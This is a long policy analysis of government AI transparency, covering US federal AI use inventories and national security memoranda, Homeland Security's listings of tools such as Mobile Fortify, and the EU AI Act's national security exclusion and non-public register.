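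The points and the cut-off are more sensitive than the indicators. Suppose the cut-off is 10 points, and a model gives 6 for a fast-growing bank balance, 5 for renting several garages and 3 for registering several vehicles. A cheat who meets all three indicators scores 14. If he knows only the indicators, he has to hide all three to be safe. If he also knows the points and the cut-off, he can hide just the garages and score 9, which is below the cut-off. An innocent person who has inherited money and rents garages for a small business scores 11. She needs to know the indicators to explain herself, but not the points. The case for publishing the indicators is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing the points, although somebody independent would still need the points to test whether the model discriminates.

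The serious objection to releasing code like BOSCO's is the risk of attack. Once the rules are public, releasing the code adds little to the risk of evasion. A dishonest applicant might find a bug that grants the discount by mistake, but the ministry can fix it, and someone reading the code could also find a bug that wrongly refuses widows.

In a machine-learning system, the code may be fairly standard, while the decision rules are in the weights, which are numbers the system has learned from data. In that case, a group like Civio would learn very little from the code alone. If the government also had to release the weights, a fraudster who obtained them could run the model privately and test invented claims until one passed.

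## United States inventories of federal AI use

The US government's public inventory of its AI for 2025 has 3,611 entries, compared with the 136 records that a researcher had collected from the British equivalent by August 2026. Federal police and immigration agencies have to contribute to the US inventory, but the military and the intelligence agencies do not. From October 2024, separate rules required agencies to list their riskiest national security AI privately for the White House. President Trump withdrew those rules in June 2026.

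### The duty to publish

The duty to inventory AI uses began with *Executive Order 13960*, which President Trump signed in 2020. According to govCDOiq's *Federal AI Use Case Repository*, the order requires agencies to list their current and planned "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI and to share the lists with the public as far as practicable. Congress wrote the inventories into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Act directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to require them for five years, so the statutory duty expires in early 2028 unless Congress renews it.

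OMB decides what the lists contain. In April 2025 its director, Russell Vought, replaced the Biden administration's rules, M-24-10, with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memorandum requires agencies to inventory their uses of AI at least once a year, send the inventory to OMB and post a public version. Its definition of AI is narrower than the British standard's definition of an algorithmic tool. It excludes programs that only follow human-written rules, so software like Spain's BOSCO would not need an entry.

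OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list tools that they are developing, testing or fully using. A tool they have stopped using stays on the list for one more year. Officials who are unsure should "err on the side of inclusion". For 20 everyday uses, such as drafting documents or unlocking a phone with a face scan, an agency can normally make one collective declaration. Every other use gets its own entry, which covers the problem the agency wants to solve, the tool's output, its supplier and its data.

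The strictest duties apply to high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. M-25-21 presumes that many police and border uses are high-impact, including face recognition, crime forecasts and risk assessments of foreign visitors. An agency must test such a tool, assess its effects, monitor it and, where appropriate, offer people human review and an appeal. An agency had to stop using any tool that did not meet these requirements by 3 April 2026, unless its chief AI officer had granted a waiver.

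### What agencies can leave out

The inventory duty applies to every agency "except for the Department of Defense and elements of the Intelligence Community". These exclusions do not depend on how sensitive a system is, so the Defense Department can leave out software that sorts job applications as well as software that finds targets. Outside national security systems, the department must still apply the safeguards for high-impact AI and publish a summary of any waiver. It might therefore disclose that it waived a safeguard for a tool that appears on no public list.

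The guidance also excludes individual AI systems used "as a component of a National Security System or within the Intelligence Community", so a civilian agency can omit part of its own work. This matters most at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, which combine ordinary law enforcement with national security work. Just Security had proposed that agencies record why each system belongs in this category and that OMB or a senior defence or intelligence office review the decision, but M-25-21 requires neither step.

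Civilian agencies can also withhold individual uses from the public if sharing them "would be inconsistent with applicable law and governmentwide policy", for instance because an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applies. They must still report these uses to OMB, which in effect keeps a non-public register, whereas British departments can leave a tool off their register without telling anyone. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. The guidance also prohibits withholding for reasons such as "a desire to conceal inefficiency, violations of law, or administrative error".

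Suppose that several agencies use the same face-matching program, and that it counts as high-impact in each case.

| Who uses the program | Public inventory | Private filing with OMB | Private filing with the White House's national security adviser, October 2024 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration officers, in the street | Yes | Yes | No |
| Immigration officers, in secret investigations that an entry would expose | No | Yes | No |
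| Immigration officers, as part of a national security system | No | No | Yes |
| Soldiers at a barracks gate, on an ordinary computer system | No | No | No |
| The CIA, as part of a national security system | No | No | Yes |

Neither set of rules requires the Defense Department to include the barracks gate in a list filed with anyone outside the department, though its chief AI officer must keep track of the department's high-impact uses. Since June 2026, the immigration officers' national security system and the CIA's have been in much the same position, at least until new rules require a list.

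Outsiders cannot tell how many uses the civilian agencies have withheld. M-24-10 required agencies, including the Defense Department, to publish totals for uses they did not list individually. M-25-21 does not, though an agency that waives a safeguard for a withheld tool must still include that tool in a published total. OMB could reasonably ask for a published total of all withheld uses.

### The 2025 inventory

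OMB published the combined inventory, which has 3,611 entries, on 14 April 2026. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which works from OMB's data file, agencies had fully deployed 1,040 (29%), were piloting 440, were still developing or buying 1,479 and had retired 314. The other 338 have no stage listed. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes all the entries as active or planned uses, including the retired ones. Science is the largest topic, with 758 entries, and law enforcement has 285.

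Estimates of growth depend on the 2024 count used. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the American think tank Brookings, puts the increase at 69%, and Sanders and Schneier put it at 70%. With a later count of 3,611, both figures imply about 2,130 uses in 2024. An increase of 105% would require a 2024 count of about 1,760, probably from an earlier version of that year's list. If so, 70% is the better figure because it is based on two fuller lists.

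Neither percentage measures how fast the government's use of AI grew. OMB clarified its instructions in both years, and nine of the 41 agencies that reported in 2025 did so for the first time. Brookings found that offices disagreed about what to count, and some listed statistical programming languages such as R. The inventories also leave out AI introduced by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team.

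Agencies reported 445 uses as high-impact, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024, they gave the Biden administration's equivalent labels to 351 uses, or 16.5%. The definition had since narrowed. The older labels covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the newer one requires AI to be a principal basis for it. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 175 of those with the older labels were still classed as high-impact and 32 were not. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department tools for law enforcement. The downgraded tools included machine learning that sorts threats at FBI field offices.

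An agency that drops a tool's high-impact label no longer has to apply the safeguards or describe them. Brookings found that even when agencies kept the label, they left out some of the required information for more than 85% of the tools in full use.

### Homeland Security and Mobile Fortify

The Department of Homeland Security published its inventory on 28 January 2026, the deadline. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 uses. Of these, 86 were in law enforcement, and 35 of those were high-impact. Nextgov described all 238 as deployed but also noted that the systems were at various stages. The figures in FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) add up to 205 active uses. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reported 83 uses, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reported 51, nearly twice as many as the year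 before.

The department's earlier lists had been unreliable. According to Nextgov, its inspector general reported in February 2025 that the department had initially omitted 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system.

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets officers compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. ICE and CBP began using it in May 2025, and the news site 404 Media revealed it in June. The Department of Homeland Security left the app out when it updated its inventory that summer, and first listed it in January 2026, eight months after officers began using it. Yearly inventories allow a delay of that length, and before the listing, the people officers scanned had to rely on the press to learn about the app.

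The entry confirmed the press reports. In it, ICE also labelled the app high-impact and admitted that it had not finished assessing the app's effects or working out how to monitor them. It acknowledged that the app had no appropriate fail-safe and that people had no way to appeal against the result. These admissions would help a person the app had misidentified, or a member of Congress who wanted to limit its use, but would be of little use to someone trying to evade it. Because the department has now officially acknowledged the app, it would also struggle to defend a Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that something exists.

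Under M-25-21, ICE had until 3 April to complete the safeguards, waive them or stop using the app. The department did not publish an updated inventory until July. By then, it had generally filled in the missing sections for its high-impact tools, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). For those three months, the public could not tell from the inventory whether officers were still using tools that the rules no longer allowed.

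### Changes to the high-impact labels

An agency can avoid the safeguards by deciding that a tool is not a principal basis for decisions. In January, Homeland Security reported that 46 of its tools fell into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact but did not meet the definition of high-impact. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE's deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department argued that ELITE only produces standardised addresses, which do not significantly affect anyone. This argument seems weak, because the tool's full name includes the words "Targeting for Enforcement" and a wrong address could send officers to a stranger's home, though they may well check it first.

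Agencies within the department also apply the definition of "high-impact" differently, so a count of high-impact tools partly reflects how each agency interprets it. Brookings found that ICE removed the label when it judged that a tool's output was not the principal basis for a decision, while CBP kept the label on some tools whose output it said was not the sole basis.

The July update changed several labels. CBP removed the high-impact label from a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity without giving a reason, and deleted its published description of the tool's safeguards. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each such decision, as far as the law allows. Unless CBP published its reasons elsewhere, it appears to have broken that rule. Homeland Security did explain why it downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, describing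 the database as an advanced search function.

ICE reclassified a licence plate reader from full use back to a pilot and deleted the tool's safeguards section, where every answer had been "in-progress". Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards, but this tool had been operational since September 2025. Another tool, which helped staff handle questions from air travellers, disappeared from the list without explanation. Under the guidance, a retired tool normally stays on the list for another year, although the department may have moved this one to its collective declaration.

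Other changes made the inventory more informative. ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, labeled one screening tool high-impact. ICE also recorded that it had retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely people were to disappear during their immigration cases.

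### What publication made possible

Readers could trace these changes because the department had published both versions. Only officials could have seen the same changes in the private list at OMB. Journalists and campaigners could ask why CBP had deleted a description of safeguards, even though the department did not answer FedScoop's questions before the article was published.

OMB makes this kind of checking harder than necessary by letting agencies remove the identification number from each public entry. Brookings had to match uses by agency and name instead. Removing the number has no obvious security purpose, since the entry is already public.

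The inventory can also give people a chance to object before an agency starts using a tool, because it includes tools still in development. Sanders and Schneier learned from it that the Federal Bureau of Prisons was developing a system to predict misconduct by newly admitted inmates. It also listed a system that the Department of Veterans Affairs was developing to listen to calls to its crisis line and assess the caller's risk of suicide.

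Sanders and Schneier found that descriptions of each tool were typically a single sentence and rarely longer than a paragraph. The lack of detail is partly due to OMB's form, which has a field for whether an agency has tested a high-impact tool but none for the results, such as error rates. Someone whom Mobile Fortify misidentifies could learn from the inventory that ICE had no appeal process in January 2026, but not how often the app makes mistakes.

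### The 2024 rules for national security AI

The Biden administration wrote separate rules for AI in national security systems. In October 2024, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, known as NSM-25, told agencies to use powerful AI for national security "with appropriate safeguards". A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, set out those safeguards. The framework applied to national security systems at any agency, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

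The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also barred them from letting AI make the final decision on an asylum claim, and from removing humans from the critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other prohibitions were weaker than they sounded. The ban on using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike did not apply if the agency had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw it. The ban on "unlawfully" suppressing free speech only repeated existing law.

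The framework allowed other risky uses but classed them as high-impact. This label covered AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions that could seriously endanger security, rights or safety. The framework presumed that it applied, for example, to AI that heavily influenced whether officials classed someone as a suspected terrorist, if this could affect the person's liberty, job or immigration status. Agencies had to weigh the risks and benefits of such a system, test it in realistic conditions and check whether it worked worse for some groups of people.

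Every year, each agency had to send the president's national security adviser a list of its high-impact AI uses. Agencies did not have to list uses with less impact. Each entry had to describe the system, its purpose, its expected benefits, its risks and how the agency was managing them. Only officials could read this list, though it had to include details that the public inventory sometimes lacks.

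A chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year and could renew the waiver. The officer first had to consult colleagues such as the agency's civil liberties staff, and find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks, block critical operations or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The agency's leaders had to be told of the waiver immediately, and the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. Every year, each department would publish its total number of waivers and the number still active. Readers could tell from the active waivers the maximum number of systems running without a full set of safeguards, but not what those systems did.

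At least once a year, civil liberties officers also had to report on their oversight of AI, including any misuse, and publish as much of the report as secrecy allowed.

### The rules that replaced them

These rules are no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The framework was written to carry out a section of NSM-25, so it almost certainly counts as associated guidance.

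NSPM-11 does not itself require an inventory of AI. It gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy with "implementation and reporting requirements". The policy is supposed to follow M-25-21 where appropriate, so it could bring back a list of high-impact systems, but it could equally keep M-25-21's safeguards without the list.

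Another directive, NSPM-12, sets deadlines for managing inventories of national security systems, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. The directive's purpose is cybersecurity, so the inventories might list a watchlist system as needing protection from hackers without recording that it uses AI or how the AI's errors affect people.

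The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that NSPM-11 gives agencies no practical method for protecting rights. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also criticised its references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. NSPM-11 forbids agencies to use AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". But the surveillance ban covers only what was already illegal, and outsiders cannot check whether agencies are obeying either ban if they do not know which systems exist.

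Both sets of rules can be criticised for letting the executive branch supervise itself. Under the 2024 framework, agencies reported to their own leaders and to a presidential adviser, who had little incentive to object to a system the president wanted to use. Neither document gives anyone a right to sue. However, under the framework, civil liberties officers had to include waivers in the reports to Congress that a 2007 law requires. Before the framework was published, Just Security had asked for much more, including mandatory reviews of whether agencies could declassify their inventories and impact assessments. It also asked for yearly statistics on how many people the systems affected, modelled on the surveillance figures that intelligence agencies already publish.

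The Trump administration defends the change partly on grounds of speed. The White House says in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. On accountability, NSPM-11 cites an "unbroken chain of command" from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out missions. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for obeying the law.

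The chain of command has an advantage over public disclosure because a commander can order staff to switch off a faulty system, while a member of the public can only complain. But commanders can act only on problems they hear about. Under the 2024 rules, the head of the department had to be told about a waived safeguard within three days. NSPM-11 itself requires agencies to report a waiver only when they make an exception for a contractor that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, and it gives them 30 days to tell the White House.

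### What the Anthropic dispute revealed

A contract dispute in 2026 revealed information about military AI that no inventory had shown. According to Brookings, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American company. The Next Web reported in October that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In September a federal appeals court upheld the label two to one.

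Brookings cites *Wall Street Journal* reports from around the same time that the Defense Department used Claude, through a contract with Palantir, to help with the attack on Venezuela in which American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. These reports, like the newspaper's later one about targets in Iran, are not official acknowledgements.

The public inventory could not have included these operations. Even if Congress ended the Defense Department's exclusion, the exclusion for national security systems would still cover a model that helps plan a raid. The government also had reason to keep that use secret beforehand, because a warning could have cost lives.

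That reason does not extend to the terms on which the military uses commercial AI. Whether the government will accept a ban on using a model for domestic mass surveillance is a question of policy, and a foreign enemy would learn very little about any operation from the answer. The department could have stated in an inventory that it used commercial language models and whether its contracts restricted surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress could then have debated those terms without waiting for a dispute between a supplier and the Pentagon.

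Disputes like this are also an unreliable source of information. Each side reveals what helps its own case, and most contractors have good commercial reasons not to argue with the government in public. NSPM-11 gives them another reason, because it orders agencies to ensure that no supplier can block the use of a system the military depends on, and to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

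## The EU AI Act: the national security exclusion and the non-public register

The EU AI Act keeps AI used for security out of public view in two ways. If a system serves only national security, the Act does not apply and nobody has to register it. If it serves ordinary policing, migration or border control, it is registered in the non-public section of the EU database. Mobile Fortify, the face recognition app used by American immigration officers, eventually appeared in a public inventory, but a European border force using the same app would describe it only to the Commission and national supervisors. That entry would also contain less detail than a state school must publish about software that grades exams.

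### What the exclusion covers

Article 2(3) excludes some systems from the Act's scope, so an agency can rely on it without telling anyone. According to *Article 2*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the Act, the rules do not cover a system in so far as it is sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is an intelligence service, a police force or a private company, and whether or not the user has modified the system.

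The EU AI Act's national security exclusion depends on what a system is used for, regardless of who uses it. British and American rules mostly exempt whole bodies, such as MI5 and the US Defense Department. Under the EU Act, a defence ministry that uses AI to sift applications for office jobs probably has to follow the same rules as other employers, because hiring clerks is not a military purpose. But a police force is exempt when it uses a system purely to protect national security.

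Once the Act's duties take effect, the rules for a program that searches recorded camera footage for particular faces will depend on what people use it for.

| Who uses the program, and why | Does the Act apply? | Entry in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence service, only to find suspected terrorists | No | None |
| Police, in the same counter-terrorism operation | No | None |
| Police, to find a burglar | Yes | Non-public section |
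| A stadium, to identify banned fans | Yes | Public section |

If police who borrowed the program for counter-terrorism later use it to look for a burglar, they become responsible for making it comply with the Act. They have to assess its effects on people's rights and register it before the first search. They may also become its legal provider, because they have given it a new purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the Act, requires the original supplier to share technical documents and known failures with a new provider. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system. A company that sells to intelligence services could easily add that sentence to its contracts, and the police would then have to find the program's weaknesses themselves.

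A supplier that sells a program for both national security and other purposes from the start has to comply with the Act, because the national security exclusion covers only programs sold exclusively for that purpose. An intelligence service can still use the program without registering anything.

Outsiders would struggle to notice when police who had used an AI system against terrorists began using it against burglars. The supervisor has no record of the earlier use, and the police decide whether a case concerns national security. *Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by the London civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes a warning from journalists that police with "national security concerns" could now freely use AI to watch climate protests. Statewatch is more cautious, because governments and EU institutions have long disagreed about how far national security falls outside EU law.

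### National security in the treaty and the courts

Governments base the exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. In *Recital 24* (Mishcon de Reya), the legislators cite that article and add that public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. On this view, Article 2(3) merely repeats a limit the treaty already places on the EU.

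In two rulings in October 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a broad version of governments' argument that national security puts surveillance measures outside EU law. *Privacy International* concerned British powers to make telecoms companies hand bulk data about people's communications to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data. The court held that EU privacy rules applied because the measures placed duties on private companies. Only activity that the state carried out entirely by itself stayed outside EU law.

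In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes that governments responded in 2021 by trying to add a broad exclusion, covering companies as well as the state, to a proposed regulation on electronic privacy. They later put almost the same words into the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou says this arguably contradicts the court's case law, which overrides the Act, because Article 2(3) does not distinguish between what a state does itself and what it does through companies.

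The two rulings may not extend to the AI Act's national security exclusion. The court was interpreting privacy laws that already bound the companies, and it refused to let governments set those laws aside. The AI Act, however, places no duties on national security systems. Holding that the EU must write such a rule would be a much bigger step than telling a government to obey an existing one.

The rulings are more useful against a government that applies the exclusion too broadly. The court reads security exceptions strictly, so a government might have to show that a system serves only national security. EU data protection law can also apply where the AI Act does not. If an intelligence service takes its footage from a private railway company, for example, the 2020 rulings suggest that the company's involvement makes EU privacy rules apply. Those rules could help someone challenge the use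 of the footage, but they would not require the program to be listed on any register.

A challenger would still have to show where national security ends. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the court defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state, including against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. The Act does cover public security, which EU law defines in similar terms. The court said that a threat to national security is grave and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security also covers the general, permanent risk of serious crime.

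After a specific warning of an attack on a station, a search for the suspects is plainly a matter of national security. If the police keep the program running for two more years because stations are always possible targets, they seem to be protecting public security. No rule sets the day on which the purpose changes, and the supplier cannot know that day when selling the product. Until somebody brings a case, the Commission and national authorities have to enforce the boundary, and Vogiatzoglou expects countries to differ considerably.

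Commercial pressure may limit the exclusion more than the courts do. Intelligence services often depend on commercial suppliers, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that developing a separate product only for national security will be profitable. If suppliers don't develop one, intelligence services would end up with software that meets the Act's standards. This would help people whom the software might otherwise misidentify, but neither they nor a supervisor would learn from this that an intelligence service was using it.

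The Council of Europe's AI convention also has an exclusion for national security, but it restates governments' human rights obligations. These include obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no such exclusion.

### What the restricted entries leave out

Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the Commission runs the EU database with the member states. Article 49 requires providers to register before they sell a system or put it into service, and public bodies to register before they use one. Systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead, and Article 49 does not specify who may read those.

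The non-public section holds registrations for face recognition and other biometric systems, risk assessments and similar tools used in policing, migration, asylum and border control. Among national authorities, only those that supervise AI in these fields, normally the data protection authorities, have access.

In the text published by the European Commission, Article 49(4) lets only the Commission and national authorities read the restricted entries. That leaves out the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI at EU bodies, including the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex. It would be strange if the Supervisor could not read the entries, and Statewatch assumes that it can.

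The restricted entries are also shorter. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out what each entry contains, and Article 49(4) removes some of it.

| Information | Public section | Non-public section |
|---|---|---|
| Names and contact details of the provider, its representative and whoever files the entry | Yes | Yes |
| Trade name and reference | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose, components and functions | Yes | Yes |
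| Data used and operating logic | Yes | No |
| Status, such as in service or recalled | Yes | Yes |
| Details and scan of any certificate from an outside assessor | Yes | No |
| Member states where the system is available | Yes | Yes |
| Declaration that the system complies with EU law | Yes | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No |
| Link to more information | Optional | No |
| Names and contact details of the deployer and whoever files for it | Yes | Yes |
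| Link to the provider's entry | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Summary of any data protection impact assessment | Yes | No |

Counted individually, a full public entry has 18 fields, 13 from the provider and five from the deployer. A restricted entry has ten.

Criminals cannot read the non-public section, so these omissions only keep information from supervisors and the Commission. The omissions do have a security rationale, because a central database explaining how police systems work in every member state would be a very attractive target for hackers. That is a good reason to leave out the operating logic and the instructions. It is a weaker reason to leave out the certificate and the declaration of conformity, which mainly show that somebody has checked the system or vouched for it.

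A national supervisor can get some of the missing information in other ways. Deployers normally have to send it their fundamental rights impact assessments, and it can demand documents and inspect systems. The omissions matter more to the Commission, which is the only reader with a view of the whole EU but does not normally supervise police forces. If two countries bought the same risk-scoring program and only one fed it social media data, the Commission would see two nearly identical entries.

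The public cannot see entries in the non-public register, and the police might not notify the people most affected either. Deployers generally have to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Police forces, however, follow a separate data protection law that lets them delay, restrict or omit this notice, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation. Someone whom border police wrongly flag may therefore have no public register to check or notice to contest.

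Details of the product can also become public by accident. If the supplier of the face-search program also sells it to stadiums, the supplier has to describe the program's data and operating logic in the public section. A criminal could read that description and reasonably assume that the police version works in much the same way. The restricted section would still conceal that a particular police force uses the program.

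Tests on real people outside a laboratory also need entries in the register. According to Statewatch, the public can read these only if the company or body running the test agrees. Entries for police and border systems also leave out a summary of the test plan, one of five fields reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*. Police can test a system without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must not harm those people, and the police must delete their data afterwards, but a person who does not know about a test would find it hard to complain if either rule were broken.

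### Providers who decide that a system is not high-risk

A provider can conclude that a system in one of the listed fields is not high-risk after all. It has to show that the system poses no significant risk because it meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement;
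- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a program that scores each asylum applicant's honesty could not qualify as a narrow procedural tool. One that sorts asylum files by language probably could.

The provider makes this decision alone, but it has to write down its reasoning and register the system. The Commission proposed abolishing that registration in the Digital Omnibus. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared an enforcement loophole, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Parliament and the governments restored the duty to register in their May 2026 deal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

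The final regulation kept the registration but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds or list the countries where the system is available. They must still name the condition they rely on if the entry is in the public section, so readers can question whether a particular system is a "narrow procedural task", but they don't have to name it in the non-public section. Article 49(4) still lists the field for countries as part of a restricted entry, although the amendment deleted that field from Annex VIII.

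A supervisor who opens such an entry learns the system's name, its purpose and whether it is in use, but not why the provider thinks the rules do not apply. The supervisor can request the written assessment, which would be easy for a few entries. With several hundred, someone would have to choose which assessments to request without knowing the providers' reasons, the information that would help most in choosing.

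US Homeland Security argued publicly that a deportation tool merely standardised addresses. The argument was weak, and anyone could dispute it because it was public. A European provider that makes an equally weak argument about a police tool has to defend it only if a supervisor asks.

### Annual reports on face recognition

The Act bans police from using facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places in real time, with some exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to look for people suspected of certain listed crimes. A country that wants to use these exceptions must pass a law with detailed rules. A court or administrative authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency police can start first and apply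 for approval within 24 hours.

The police must notify the supervisor of every use. The supervisor reports the approvals and refusals to the Commission each year, and the Commission publishes its own yearly report based on what it receives. The published report cannot include "sensitive operational data".

The Act defines sensitive operational data as operational data about preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime "the disclosure of which could jeopardise the integrity of criminal proceedings". Statewatch objects that the Act does not define "operational data" itself, that it is unclear who decides what is sensitive, and that the original proposal did not contain the term. It expects that the public will get a "sanitised, partial version" of the supervisors' reports.

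The definition is arguably narrower than Statewatch fears, because it requires a possible harm to criminal proceedings. If French police used live face recognition 40 times in a year and the courts refused six requests, publishing those two numbers could hardly damage a trial. If a small country used it only once, the number might confirm to a suspect how the police had found them, but the Commission could avoid that by grouping small countries together. The definition does not justify leaving out refusals, error rates or the types of crime involved. However, outsiders who suspect that a government has removed too much have no unredacted report to check against.

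Even the supervisors may receive less information about searches of recorded footage. Article 26(10), as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires police to send supervisory authorities yearly reports on these searches but lets police leave out sensitive operational data. Leaving data out to protect trials from publicity makes little sense when the report is confidential and the official receiving it has a duty of secrecy.

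### When registration starts

The 2026 amendments moved most of the duties for high-risk systems but left some older dates in place.

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The national security exclusion and most of the bans, including the limits on live face recognition |
| 2 August 2026 | On paper, the articles on registration and the EU database |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for new high-risk systems in policing, migration and border control |
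| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems that public authorities use |
| 31 December 2030 | The Act's rules for AI in large EU databases that were in use before 2 August 2027 |

Read literally, the Act applies the registration duty in Article 49 from 2 August 2026. Article 113 makes that the general starting date, with exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 49 is in Section 5. On this reading, police who began using a new high-risk system in September 2026 had to register it first.

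They could not have done so, because the database did not exist. The Commission now expects to open it only in the second half of 2027 (Henning, 2026, *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*). Henning noted that the amendment did not change the registration article, which could imply that the original deadline still stood.

A better reading is that the registration duty covers no systems until December 2027. Article 49 applies to "high-risk" systems, and the rule that makes a police or border system high-risk is Article 6, which is in the postponed Section 1. Article 6 also sets the conditions for providers to judge that a system is not high-risk, so the duty to register those systems would start at the same time. Article 49 does refer directly to the list of uses in Annex III, which could be read as enough to identify the systems without Article 6. But it would be odd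 to make people register systems as high-risk more than a year before any rule classified them that way. For new police, migration and border systems, 2 December 2027 is therefore the most sensible starting date, and the database should be open by then.

The limits on live face recognition, which have applied since February 2025, include a requirement that police register the system. They can postpone registration in an emergency but must register without delay afterwards. Police cannot register at all until the Commission opens the database.

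If a system is already in service when the high-risk rules start, those rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service that was updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect, though 2030 is the more relevant year for many police forces.

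According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, if a supplier has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, the extra time also covers later units of the same type and model. A company could sell a risk-scoring program to one police force in November 2027 and identical copies to 20 others in 2029, and none of them would have to meet the high-risk rules before August 2030. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the delay gave companies an incentive to release their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations. A supervisor who opens the restricted section in early 2028 may therefore find very few entries, and could not tell from them how much AI the police were using.

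The longest delay is for the EU's own databases on travellers, migrants and criminal records. If these systems were in use before 2 August 2027, the Act covers their AI only from 31 December 2030. The databases include the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to share alerts, and the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which is meant to screen visitors who do not need a visa. According to Statewatch, ETIAS and the visa database will use algorithms to decide whether a traveller might pose a security, migration or health risk.

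Statewatch calls this a "total exemption", which is a slight overstatement. The European Commission notes in its published FAQ that the bans apply to every AI system regardless of age, and that the EU must take the Act into account if it evaluates these databases or amends the laws behind them before the deadline. The existence of the databases is also public, since the EU set them up through published legislation. The delay postpones the detailed duties, such as testing and documentation, for systems that will assess millions of people. Many of those people live outside the EU, where the Act does not give them a right to an explanation.

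### How governments and police obtained these terms

The Commission's original 2021 proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). Governments then negotiated their own version in the Council, starting with a compromise text under Slovenia's presidency. The detailed exclusion for national security entered the Act in the last stage of talks with Parliament, despite opposition from ECNL and other groups, which feared that governments would use it for matters such as border management.

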